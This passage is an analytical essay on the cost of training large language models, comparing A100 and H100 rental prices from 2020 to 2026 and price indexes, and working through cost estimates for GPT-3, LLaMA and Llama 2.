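Few developers would sign a three-year contract for a single training run. A 21-day run costs about $2,100 per chip at AWS's launch list price, while a three-year commitment costs $38,000 per chip. The commitment saves money only if the customer would otherwise rent at list price for more than about 13 months. Cottier and colleagues use the three-year price as a stand-in for the prices developers negotiate. They asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that actual prices could be far below published ones, even for shorter commitments.

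Outside evidence supports this for the A100. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed startups and larger companies and found a price of about $1.50 per A100-hour (Patel, 2023, *The AI Brick Wall*). This was a baseline for clusters of 256 chips with fast networking, and some customers got better deals. Azure's published price for a three-year commitment was $1.36 at the time, and AWS's had been $1.45 at launch. The surveyed price was therefore 4% to 10% above the three-year prices, although Patel notes that most customers didn't want to commit for three years to a chip released in 2020. AWS's list price was almost three times the surveyed price.

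Large customers, however, didn't necessarily pay $1.50 per A100-hour. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, cited by Cottier and colleagues, puts the cost of the cluster at $2,500 an hour. Spread over 1,024 chips, that is about $2.44 per A100-hour, well above a three-year price. The log's figure may be only approximate, and the chips had 80 gigabytes of memory.

For BLOOM, Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate of $1.99 million works out to $1.71 per A100-hour. That falls between Patel's survey price and the rate in Meta's log. For large A100 runs from 2021 to early 2023, a range of about $1.40 to $2.50 covers all three prices, and about $1.50 to $1.70 seems a reasonable central value.

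The dating step can be off by several months, but this usually matters little. For GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, the rule with the default training time would date the purchase of computing time to December 2022, although Cottier and colleagues note elsewhere that the model had finished training in August 2022. They found that their results weren't very sensitive to the two-month allowance, because their price data was sparse and prices didn't change much over time. An error of several months would matter more when prices move quickly, as H100 prices have since 2023.

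The three-year default also works better for large clouds than for specialists. In mid-2026, AWS charged 57% less than its list price for a three-year commitment. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, a company that collects GPU prices, puts the market price of a three-year A100 rental only 16% below that of a one-month rental. These long-term prices are Ornn's estimates, and customers can't necessarily rent at them. Even so, the gap between the two discounts suggests that much of AWS's discount makes up for a high list price. Taking 57% off a specialist cloud's price would probably correct for that high list price twice.

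### A100 prices from 2020 to 2026

The A100 reached the large clouds within a few months of its launch. Trader reports that Google introduced A100 servers in July 2020, Microsoft offered a preview in August, and Oracle and AWS followed in September and November. AWS's one-year price at launch was about $20 per server-hour, according to Millman in *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning*.

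The table lists A100 prices with the date and type of each. Prices are not adjusted for inflation, and AWS prices are for 40-gigabyte chips unless otherwise noted.

| Date | Price per A100-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $4.10 | AWS list price | Trader |
| November 2020 | about $2.50 | AWS, one-year commitment | Millman |
| November 2020 | $1.45 | AWS, three-year commitment | Trader |
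| By early 2022 | about $2.44 | Cluster rate in Meta's OPT-175B training log, 80 GB | Cottier and colleagues |
| January 2023 | about $1.50 | Survey baseline for 256-chip clusters | Patel |
| January 2023 | $1.36 | Azure, three-year commitment | Patel |
| April 2026 | $1.30 | AWS spot price | Vantage |
| July 2026 | $2.74 | AWS list price, in force since June 2025 | Holori |
| July 2026 | $1.74 | AWS, one-year commitment | Holori |
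| July 2026 | $1.17 | AWS, three-year commitment | Holori |
| Mid-2026 | $1.48 | AWS Capacity Block | AWS |
| Mid-2026 | $2.21 | AWS Capacity Block, 80 GB | AWS |
| November 2026 | $0.53 | Cheapest listing on Vast.ai, PCIe version | overfeed.news |

All these prices are between about $1.15 and $2.50, except AWS's list price and the cheapest marketplace listing. The A100's price has not fallen nearly as much as newer chips have improved. Most of the apparent price movement in the table comes from changes in contract type.

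AWS's list price is a particularly poor record of the market. *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (AWS, 2025) reports a 33% cut in the on-demand price of AWS's A100 servers from 1 June 2025. The cut brought the price down to $21.96, so on 31 May it was $32.77. That was the same as at launch four and a half years earlier, although the market had since gone through a severe shortage and then a glut.

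H100 prices illustrate those swings. H100 rents fell from $8 an hour during the shortage to $2 about a year later, according to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, the founder of the AI hosting company Featherless, which Willison (2024) summarizes in *11th October 2024*. Cheah attributed the drop to customers reselling reserved capacity, more developers adapting open models instead of training their own, and fewer new companies building large models from scratch.

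Customers with longer contracts saw smaller price swings. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 to $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, a drop of 44% at the midpoint. Cheah's figures imply a 75% drop in a much shorter time. If A100 contracts behaved the same way, the 2023 shortage would have hurt customers looking for chips at short notice more than developers who had already signed contracts.

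By October 2025, a customer could rent an H100 for a year at about $1.70 an hour. That was only slightly more than an A100 had cost in Patel's survey, and the H100 had about three times the peak throughput. This put pressure on anyone still charging $4.10 an hour for an A100, and it probably explains AWS's price cut better than the reason AWS gave, that it was passing on savings from its growing scale.

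AWS cut A100 prices less for committed customers, by 31% for one-year commitments and 25% for three-year ones. Holori lists a three-year price of $9.37 after the cut, which implies about $12.50 before it, more than the $11.57 at launch. The launch price was probably for customers who paid for all three years up front, while the price Holori lists requires no advance payment. Under the same payment terms, the price may therefore have fallen more since 2020 than the table shows.

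Demand for the A100 held up despite cheaper H100s. In November 2025, when some investors doubted that customers would keep paying for old GPUs, *Charts of the Week* from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz concluded that there still appeared to be demand for A100s. It also warned that rental terms differ too much for clean comparisons.

Prices then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm attributes this to a surge in the use of AI, including open models, and to new funding for AI developers. On-demand H100 capacity had sold out by February. The price of an H100 server in Ohio through AWS's Capacity Blocks rose 32%, from $31.46 an hour in March 2025 to $41.53 in mid-2026.

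The shortage also affected the A100, which was more than six years old by September 2026. Ornn reports that A100 spot prices rose by 20% between March and September 2026. Over the same period, the share of A100s on offer that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though the number on offer grew by 13%. These figures imply that the number of A100s rented through the providers Ornn tracks rose by about 37%.

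Ornn links the rise in A100 prices to open models, which customers can run on whatever hardware is cheapest. It calculates that, at September 2026 rental prices, generating text with one such model, gpt-oss-120b, costs less than half as much on an A100 as on an H100. The paper does not claim that demand for running open models caused the price rise. The calculation covers running a finished model, not training one, but developers who want A100s for training must compete with customers who rent them for other purposes.

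Posted prices moved less. Sarı's monthly median for a group of chips released between 2020 and 2023, which includes the A100 and the H100, was $1.35 per chip-hour in October 2024 and $1.60 in November 2026. This 19% rise covers more than the A100, and the mix of providers and listings changed during those two years. At the end of November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported weekly gains in rental prices for the H100 and its successor, the H200.

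### How price indexes work, and why they disagree

An estimator could use an index, which combines many prices into one number, instead of choosing among individual prices. Several companies now publish such indexes for AI chips, but the market is hard to measure because much of the business is done privately. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) describes this market as almost entirely bespoke, with each customer explaining what they need and a seller naming a price.

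Some indexes use advertised prices and others use prices from completed rentals. Advertised prices are easier to check because anyone can look them up. CF Benchmarks, a company that publishes reference prices for financial markets, set out detailed rules for an index of advertised prices in a July 2026 draft. Its *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) covers only on-demand H100s from specialist clouds and marketplaces. Every hour, the company would collect the prices, remove duplicates and errors, and take an average in which no provider has more than 25% of the weight.

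The limit on weight can change the result a great deal. Suppose a marketplace has 60 listings at $2 and eight other providers each have five listings at $3. The simple average of the 100 listings is $2.40, but limiting the marketplace to 25% of the weight raises it to $2.75.

Rules for removing errors can also remove genuine changes. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% at once drops out of the calculation until its price is close enough to the others. AWS cut its H100 list price by 44% in June 2025. CF Benchmarks leaves out large clouds, but an index that included them and used this rule might not have counted AWS's new price immediately.

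SemiAnalysis publishes hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200, a newer Nvidia chip, using prices from large clouds, specialist providers, marketplaces and resellers. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and large clouds have more weight. The firm rejects implausible jumps, and when a provider's price is missing, it reuses the last one for a limited time. The H100 index also includes the firm's surveys of contract prices. The A100 index has no survey data, so it depends entirely on prices that SemiAnalysis can collect online and is likely to miss the discounts that large training customers negotiate.

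A composite price index can miss an upturn in the rental market. In SemiAnalysis's H100 figures, one-year contract prices rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while the firm's composite index went from $2.84 to $2.80. A likely reason is that the index gives extra weight to large clouds, which change their prices less often.

Ornn instead uses completed rentals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that the two companies plan to base futures on Ornn's index so that buyers and sellers of computing time can protect themselves against price changes. The companies describe it as the first index to use only recorded transactions. Transaction prices are better evidence of what customers paid, but outsiders can't look up individual deals, and short rentals may dominate the records if large customers sign contracts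 privately.

dxFeed, a financial data company, announced that an A100 index from the analytics firm Silicon Data had joined that firm's H100 index on Refinitiv, a financial data platform. dxFeed describes the data as transactions from large clouds and companies' own clusters in several regions. In China, the price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) launched two daily series in July 2026. SMM (2026) describes one as a spot index that combines transaction data with public listings, and the other gives the listing price alone.

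EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of the H100's hourly price in mid-October 2026. The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. That was 29% higher than an index of completed rentals from specialist clouds, which stood at $2.74.

EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods, so the 29% isn't a reliable estimate of the discount customers get. But a gap in this direction is to be expected, because the median counts an expensive listing even if nobody rents at that price. The transaction index also gives more weight to larger rentals, and customers who rent a lot tend to look for cheaper sellers.

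An index of transaction prices is usually the better starting point for estimating the cost of a training run, since the estimate is meant to approximate what a customer would pay. The index price still needs adjusting if it covers short rentals of single servers and the run needed a thousand connected chips for two months. An index of advertised prices is more useful for tracking changes over time, as long as the publisher keeps the same providers and rules.

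### Matching the date to the question

A rental-price estimate for an old model can cover either what the training run cost at the time or what it would cost to repeat now. The two estimates need prices from different dates, and often different kinds of price.

An estimate of what training cost at the time should use the rental price on the day the developer secured the chips, which may be months before training began. A customer who signed a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 in October 2025 was still paying $1.70 in March 2026, when new contracts cost $2.35. AWS likewise charges for Capacity Blocks at the rate on the day of purchase, even if its prices change before the start date. Cottier and colleagues therefore estimate a procurement date instead of using the publication date.

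Patel's article applies $1.50 per A100-hour to a range of well-known models, including PaLM, which Google trained on its own chips. The results estimate what it would have cost to train those models on A100s in January 2023, and they give little information about what the original developers spent. An advantage of using one price for every model is that differences in cost come from the amount of computation and the assumed utilization, not from changes in rental prices.

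Someone who wants to repeat a run now also needs a price at which they could get the chips. A three-year commitment makes little sense for a single run, and a newcomer may not have the bargaining power that justifies using the three-year price as a stand-in. In mid-2026, AWS's Capacity Blocks would have been a more realistic basis, if AWS had enough servers free. At those rates, a million A100-hours cost about $1.5 million on 40-gigabyte chips and $2.2 million on 80-gigabyte ones. A newer chip might do the same work for less, so this is the price of repeating the run on A100s, not necessarily the lowest price of training an equivalent model.

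Comparing different kinds of price can show a trend where there is hardly any. AWS's Capacity Block price in mid-2026 was $1.48, 64% below its November 2020 list price of $4.10. But the list price itself fell by only 33%, and the three-year price by 19%, before adjusting for a difference in payment terms. Patel's survey price of $1.50 from January 2023 is almost the same as the Capacity Block price three and a half years later.

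## Estimates for GPT-3-class models

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-3 range from about $0.5 million to $12 million. Nearly all start from the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute that OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

The estimates differ partly because the estimators assumed different chips, speeds and prices, and partly because they were answering different questions. Some estimated what OpenAI's run cost in 2020, while others estimated what the same run would cost on A100s. A few of the lowest figures are for a smaller model that performs about as well as GPT-3.

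### What OpenAI's run cost in 2020

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. In June 2020, soon after the paper came out, Li calculated the cost in two steps:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 trillion FLOP/s = 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 355 years on one V100

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $4.66 million

Li rounded this down to $4.6 million. The post's main text describes the hourly price of $1.50 per V100 as the lowest three-year reserved price Li could find, but a footnote gives it as Lambda's own price, or $12 an hour for a server with eight V100s.

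The speed of 28 trillion FLOP/s is a theoretical peak at 16-bit precision, which Li calculated by doubling the V100's theoretical 32-bit peak of 14 trillion. It leaves out the chip's Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying grids of numbers, which Li says have a 16-bit peak of 112 trillion. Li doubted that they would deliver the full eightfold gain over 32-bit arithmetic, and expected a gain in practice of less than twofold for image models and up to fourfold for some language models.

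*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists a speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per V100 for GPT-3, measured by OpenAI. That is about 20% of the V100's peak, which the paper gives as 125 trillion. Li's assumed speed was therefore only 14% too high. The measured speed raises the total to 3.55 million V100-hours and the cost to $5.3 million at $1.50 an hour.

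Li expected the true cost to be higher. In TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, Li calls the calculation "extremely simplified" and points out that a real run needs many chips, which lose time exchanging data. Many people quote the $4.6 million as the cost of GPT-3, but Li's post gives it as what training would cost even on the cheapest cloud.

Patterson and colleagues also report that the run used 10,000 chips for 14.8 days. That makes 3.55 million chip-hours, but it probably isn't independent confirmation. The paper credits OpenAI with measuring the speed, the power and the total computation, but not the length of the run, so the 14.8 days may have been calculated from the other figures. OpenAI used part of a Microsoft cluster, so it may have used fewer than 10,000 chips for longer, which would leave the chip-hours unchanged. If the measured speed of 24.6 trillion operations per second includes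 calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, the true number of chip-hours could be up to a third higher.

Other writers assumed very different speeds for the same chip. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about software that tracks the energy used in training, divides GPT-3's computation by the fastest V100's peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s. It gets 27,956 days on one chip, or 77 years instead of Li's 355. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost only $1 million. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, uses 28 trillion FLOP/s as the V100's 16-bit throughput. This partly explains why its estimate of GPT-3's electricity use, 933,000 kilowatt-hours, is below the 1,287,000 that Patterson and colleagues report.

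The highest well-known estimate comes from Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 study of training costs. In 2022, he estimated that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. Elsewhere he gives GPT-3's utilization as 21%, or about 26 trillion FLOP/s. This is close to Li's speed and implies 3.32 million V100-hours, 7% more than Li's total, so almost all of the difference between their cost estimates must come from the price per V100-hour. Cottier's $12 million implies a price of about $3.60, compared with Li's $1.50.

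Both prices were available in 2020. TechTalks reports that an AWS server with eight V100s cost $10 to $30 an hour depending on the plan, or $1.25 to $3.75 per chip. Cottier's implied price is close to the top of that range, which is what a customer without a commitment would expect to pay, and Li's is near the bottom.

| Estimate | Trillion FLOP/s per V100 | V100-hours | Price per V100-hour | Cost |
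|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed from *Carbontracker*, price from Li | 130 | 671,000 | $1.50 | $1.0 million |
| Li | 28 | 3,115,000 | $1.50 | $4.7 million (published as $4.6 million) |
| Speed from Patterson and colleagues, price from Li | 24.6 | 3,546,000 | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| Speed from Patterson and colleagues, AWS prices from TechTalks | 24.6 | 3,546,000 | $1.25–$3.75 | $4.4–$13.3 million |
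| Cottier (2022) | 26 | 3,323,000 | about $3.60 (implied) | $12 million |

The upper end of Cottier's interval, $33 million, is hard to reach. At 21% utilization, it would require paying almost $10 per V100-hour, more than two and a half times the highest AWS price. At AWS prices, the chips would have to have run far more slowly than OpenAI measured.

OpenAI is unlikely to have paid list price, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and supplied the cluster. Cottier and colleagues warn that public cloud prices are less reliable for individual models when the developer has a special partnership with a cloud provider. The three-year price they use by default would also be near the bottom of the AWS range. About $4.5 million to $5.5 million is therefore a more plausible rent for OpenAI's run than $12 million. Li's total now looks more accurate than the speed used to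 calculate it.

Estimates based on the cost of owning the chips are lower. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier treats on-demand cloud prices as an upper bound on the real cost. He instead spreads the chips' purchase price over two years of use and assumes 35% utilization for every model. By this method, the most expensive of the study's 124 systems cost $3.27 million, so GPT-3, which is one of them, must have cost less. Cottier's two figures for GPT-3 therefore differ by a factor of nearly four or more.

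The assumed 35% utilization is too high for GPT-3. It gives about 2 million V100-hours, 44% fewer than the 3.55 million calculated from the measured speed. TechTalks puts the price of an Nvidia server with eight V100s at around $130,000. Over two years of continuous use, that is $0.93 per chip-hour, or $3.3 million for 3.55 million hours. The 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity would add about $130,000 at an illustrative $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. This total excludes the building and the network between servers, but a customer buying thousands of chips would also expect a discount.

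Some larger figures include the experiments before the final run. TechTalks cites an expert who estimated that finding the right configuration costs 1.5 to 5 times as much as the final run. Adding this to Li's estimate gives $11.5 million to $27.6 million. The lower figure is close to Cottier's $12 million, but Cottier's figure covers the final run alone. Cottier's 2022 estimate for all the computing, including trial and error, was $49 million.

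Cottier and colleagues used a smaller allowance in their 2024 study, based partly on evidence about GPT-3's development. They estimate that all the computation for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. For a final run costing $5.3 million, the total would be about $6.4 million to $21 million before salaries.

### The same run on A100s

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz estimated that a single GPT-3 training run would cost $560,000 on A100s. The firm used the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, at which the run's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 280,000 A100-hours. This implies a price of $2.00 per A100-hour, which was reasonable for the time, but running at peak speed requires 100% utilization.

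The firm acknowledges that training doesn't approach 100% efficiency, but adds that optimizations can shorten the run. This doesn't justify the figure, because faster software brings the chips closer to the peak performance on which the estimate is already based. Patel put the practical limit for large language models on A100s at about 60%, even with all the optimizations developed in 2022. At that limit and $2 an hour, the run would cost $930,000.

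At 45% utilization, the calculation is:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.45 × 3,600) ≈ 621,000 A100-hours

This costs $0.93 million at the $1.50 per A100-hour in Patel's survey and $2.5 million at AWS's launch list price of $4.10. The table shows the cost at other utilization rates and prices.

| Utilization | A100-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 932,000 | $1.40 million | $1.86 million | $3.82 million |
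| 45% | 621,000 | $0.93 million | $1.24 million | $2.55 million |
| 60% | 466,000 | $0.70 million | $0.93 million | $1.91 million |
| 100% | 280,000 | $0.42 million | $0.56 million | $1.15 million |

For a model of this size on A100s, 45% utilization is optimistic. Narayanan and colleagues projected 833,000 A100-hours, which corresponds to about 34%. BLOOM took 1.08 million A100-hours, or about 880,000 when scaled down to GPT-3's training compute. At $1.50 an hour, these two totals give $1.25 million and $1.32 million, so about $1.3 million is a safer central estimate than the $0.93 million implied by 45% utilization.

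The 621,000 A100-hours are 5.7 times fewer than the V100-hours in OpenAI's run. A factor of 2.5 comes from the A100's higher peak throughput, and the remaining factor of 2.3 comes from assuming 45% utilization, whereas OpenAI measured about 20%. At 20% utilization, the run would take about 1.4 million A100-hours and cost $2.1 million at $1.50 per A100-hour.

Cottier also estimated how much the cost of repeating GPT-3's training could vary between teams in 2022. His low estimate is $0.5 million, for a team that owns its chips, gets 50% utilization and trains without interruptions. He assumes that owning the chips costs 30% as much as renting them from Google Cloud at its undiscounted price of about $2.93 per A100-hour. His high estimate is $8.1 million, for a team that rents at that undiscounted price, gets 20% utilization and loses half of its computation by going back to earlier copies of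 the model.

The high case is almost 17 times as expensive as the low one. Utilization accounts for a factor of 2.5, price for 3.3 and restarts for 2. None of the assumptions is extreme, but all the unfavorable ones are unlikely to occur together. The two cases also differ in what "cost" means, since one is the cost of using owned hardware and the other is a cloud bill.

### The cost of an equally good model

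A developer can match GPT-3's performance without repeating OpenAI's training run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper from Google's DeepMind that introduced the Chinchilla model, showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. It estimates the best combination of parameters and tokens for a given amount of computation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For a model of that size, two of the paper's methods recommend 4.3 trillion and 12 trillion tokens.

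The paper fits a formula to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower loss is better. With N parameters and D tokens, the formula is:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.061 and the third is 0.251, so the limited amount of text added about four times as much to the loss as the limited number of parameters.

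Cottier used this formula to find the model that would match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least training compute. GPT-3's parameter and token counts gave a predicted loss of about 2.0025. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, a fixed amount of it allows either a large model trained on little text or a smaller model trained on more. He found the combination with the lowest loss, then reduced the compute until that lowest loss equaled GPT-3's. The result was a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute.

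The table applies the formula to GPT-3, Cottier's equivalent, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio recommended under the paper's second method.

| Model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
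| Cottier's equivalent, 15 billion parameters | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 0.141 | 0.172 | 2.003 |
| 30 billion parameters | 600 billion | 1.08 × 10²³ | 0.111 | 0.207 | 2.008 |

Cottier estimated that training the 15-billion-parameter model would cost $0.96 million at an undiscounted cloud price, with a 90% interval of $0.38 million to $2.6 million. He estimated $0.29 million for a developer with its own hardware. If he used the same Google Cloud price of $2.93 per A100-hour, $0.96 million would cover about 327,000 A100-hours, which implies 29% utilization. At 45% utilization and $1.50 per A100-hour, training would take 208,000 A100-hours and cost $0.31 million.

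Patel reports that by January 2023, MosaicML, a company that sold tools and computing for training AI models, was offering to train a model of GPT-3's quality for less than $500,000. The model had 30 billion parameters and cost $450,000. Patel calculated that the computing alone would cost $326,000 in ideal conditions, using A100s at $1.50 an hour and a utilization of 40% to 60%, depending on the size of the model.

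At $1.50 an hour, Patel's ideal cost of $326,000 buys 217,000 A100-hours. If the model trained on 600 billion tokens, as in the table, this implies 44% utilization, within the range Patel gives. MosaicML's price of $450,000 was 38% higher, and Patel notes that it included many of the software tools a customer would otherwise need staff or other suppliers for. At the same hourly rate, that price would pay for 300,000 A100-hours, enough to train the model at 32% utilization, so MosaicML could have covered the rent even if its chips had run no more efficiently than BLOOM's.

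The offer is better evidence than most of the estimates because a company that quotes a price has to pay for any mistakes in its calculation. The company could still have been selling at a loss to attract customers, but the comparison with Patel's figure gives no sign of this.

The model's similarity to GPT-3 is less certain. By the formula, the 30-billion-parameter model is very slightly worse than GPT-3, and about 10% more text would close the gap. But two models with the same loss can differ on particular tasks, partly because they learned from different text. Patel adds that the Chinchilla results have very wide error bars, although he accepts their general direction.

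Cottier gives two pieces of evidence that the method works in practice. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier and larger DeepMind model, and clearly outperformed it. Amazon's 20-billion-parameter AlexaTM, which roughly follows the recommended balance of model size and training text, beat GPT-3 on some language tests. These results make a saving of about two thirds believable, though neither shows that a 15- or 30-billion-parameter model would match GPT-3 on everything.

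MosaicML's offer was for a model with about a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, but its price is easy to confuse with estimates of around half a million dollars for a full-size GPT-3. a16z estimated $560,000, assuming a speed no one has achieved, and Cottier's low case was $0.5 million on a developer's own chips. a16z also describes other estimates as running from $500,000 to $4.6 million "depending on hardware assumptions". The lower figure is probably MosaicML's price, in which case hardware accounts for only part of the difference.

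Between Li's estimate in 2020 and MosaicML's offer, the price of training a model of GPT-3's quality fell about tenfold. Training a smaller model on more text cut the computation by a factor of 2.9, from 3.14 × 10²³ to about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. The remaining factor of 3.6 came from cheaper computation, as FLOP per dollar rose from 6.7 × 10¹⁶ to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. With cheaper computation alone, repeating OpenAI's run exactly would have cost about $1.3 million at MosaicML's rate.

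## Estimates for LLaMA, Llama 2 and GPT-4

The estimates for GPT-3 disagree partly because the estimators assumed different chip speeds. Meta published the A100-hours for its LLaMA models in February 2023, so an outsider only has to choose a rental price to estimate the cost. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later without disclosing its GPU-hours, chip count or size. The most detailed account of its training comes from anonymous sources.

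### LLaMA's published hours

Touvron and colleagues list the A100-hours for each of the four LLaMA language models in a table on carbon emissions. The speeds below are 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token, divided by those hours.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A100-hours | Implied trillion FLOP/s per chip | Implied utilization (MFU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | 135 | 43% |
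| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | 160 | 51% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 143 | 46% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 149 | 48% |
| All four | | | 1,770,394 | | |

Two checks support the figure for the largest model. Training took about 21 days on 2,048 chips, which is 1,032,192 A100-hours, only 1% more than the table gives. The implied speed is also believable:

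6 × 65.2 × 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹² ÷ (1,022,362 × 3,600) ≈ 149 trillion FLOP/s

That is 48% of the A100's peak, well above BLOOM's 32% but below the 54% that Korthikanti and colleagues measured with their improved method. Meta's engineers used part of the same method. Their code saved the intermediate results that take a lot of computation to recalculate, skipped unneeded attention scores, and had chips exchange data while calculating. As a result, LLaMA-65B needed 6% fewer A100-hours than BLOOM despite using 42% more training compute.

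Meta's code processed around 380 tokens per second on each chip, and at that speed 1.4 trillion tokens take 20.8 days on 2,048 chips. Multiplying 20.8 days by 24 hours and 2,048 chips gives 1,022,362 chip-hours, exactly the published total. The total was therefore probably calculated from the chips' speed rather than measured, and it may leave out time spent on restarts and repairs.

The effect depends on how smoothly the run went, which Touvron and colleagues don't describe. BLOOM lost little time to failures. If LLaMA-65B had lost as large a share of its time as OPT-175B did, Meta would have needed about 1.8 million A100-hours, including the lost time.

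The same table lists 809,472 A100-hours for OPT-175B. Touvron and colleagues calculated this by assuming 34 days of training on 992 chips, based on Meta's training log. The whole run took about two months, so the figure is far too low as an estimate of the A100-hours Meta reserved.

Despite these doubts, the published hours make the estimate much narrower. LLaMA-65B's size and token count alone imply between 813,000 and 2.4 million A100-hours, assuming the typical utilization range of 20% to 60%. The usual assumption of 40% gives 1.22 million, which is 19% above the published figure. For BLOOM, the same assumption gives an estimate a fifth too low.

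### Pricing LLaMA

Because the hours are fixed, the whole spread in cost comes from the price per hour. The table uses the $1.50 from Patel's survey and AWS's list price of $4.10, which still applied when Meta trained the models.

| Model | Cost at $1.50 per A100-hour | Cost at $4.10 per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | $124,000 | $338,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | $203,000 | $554,000 |
| LLaMA-33B | $796,000 | $2.17 million |
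| LLaMA-65B | $1.53 million | $4.19 million |
| All four | $2.66 million | $7.26 million |

*LLaMA-1*, a July 2023 blog post from outside Meta, uses Lambda's lower on-demand price of $1.10 per A100-hour, the lowest its author could find. At that price, training the 7B model costs about $90,000 and the 65B model about $1.1 million. Lambda might not have had 2,048 connected A100s available on demand. Both $1.10 and AWS's $4.10 may also be too low for the 80-gigabyte A100s used to train LLaMA.

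At $1.50 per A100-hour, the estimated cost of training LLaMA is $1.5 million for the largest model alone, or $2.7 million for the whole family. The total is much higher if it includes the work that led up to the final runs.

### The five months before release

Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used 2,048 A100s for approximately five months to develop the models. Taking five months as 150 days gives:

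2,048 × 150 × 24 ≈ 7.4 million A100-hours

The final training runs for the four LLaMA models add up to 1.77 million A100-hours, less than a quarter of the 7.37 million that Meta's 2,048 chips could provide in 150 days. If Meta had trained the models one after another on all 2,048 chips, the final runs would have taken 36 of those days.

The paper's energy figure implies a smaller total. Touvron and colleagues calculate energy by multiplying A100-hours by 400 watts per chip and by 1.1 to allow for cooling and other losses in the data centre, so an A100-hour uses 0.44 kilowatt-hours. They estimate that developing the models used about 2,638 megawatt-hours, which is equivalent to 6.0 million A100-hours, or about four months on 2,048 chips. Five full months would have used about 3,240 megawatt-hours.

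Touvron and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have rounded up the length of the project or allowed for periods when some of the chips were idle. The energy figure for each model does match its A100-hours, at 0.44 kilowatt-hours per A100-hour.

| What the total covers | A100-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of LLaMA-65B | 1.02 million | $1.5 million | $4.2 million |
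| Final runs of all four models | 1.77 million | $2.7 million | $7.3 million |
| Development, calculated from the energy | 6.0 million | $9.0 million | $24.6 million |
| Development, calculated from five months | 7.4 million | $11.1 million | $30.2 million |

By either calculation, development took 3.4 to 4.2 times as many A100-hours as the four final runs, and 5.9 to 7.2 times as many as the final run of LLaMA-65B alone. The ratio for LLaMA-65B is well above the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assume, although they also count smaller versions of a model in its development. Multiplying the rent for LLaMA-65B's final run by their median of 2.2 would give $3.4 million, about a third of the $9 million to $11 million in the table.

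The comparison is inexact because Cottier and colleagues' ratio measures computation, while LLaMA's measures chip-hours. Small experiments often use chips less efficiently than a well-tuned final run, and some chips were probably idle between jobs. The cost of renting the chips still depends on the hours.

LLaMA may not be unusual in this respect. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use* describes a study by Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and colleagues that examined a family of models with downloadable weights. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours. If the final runs took the other 18%, the total was 5.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs. Both LLaMA and the models in the study are families, so their developers had several sizes to test.

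### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and again published the hours for each model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 3,311,616 A100-hours on 80-gigabyte chips. Meta trained each model on 2 trillion tokens. The utilization figures below are approximate because they use the rounded parameter counts in the models' names.

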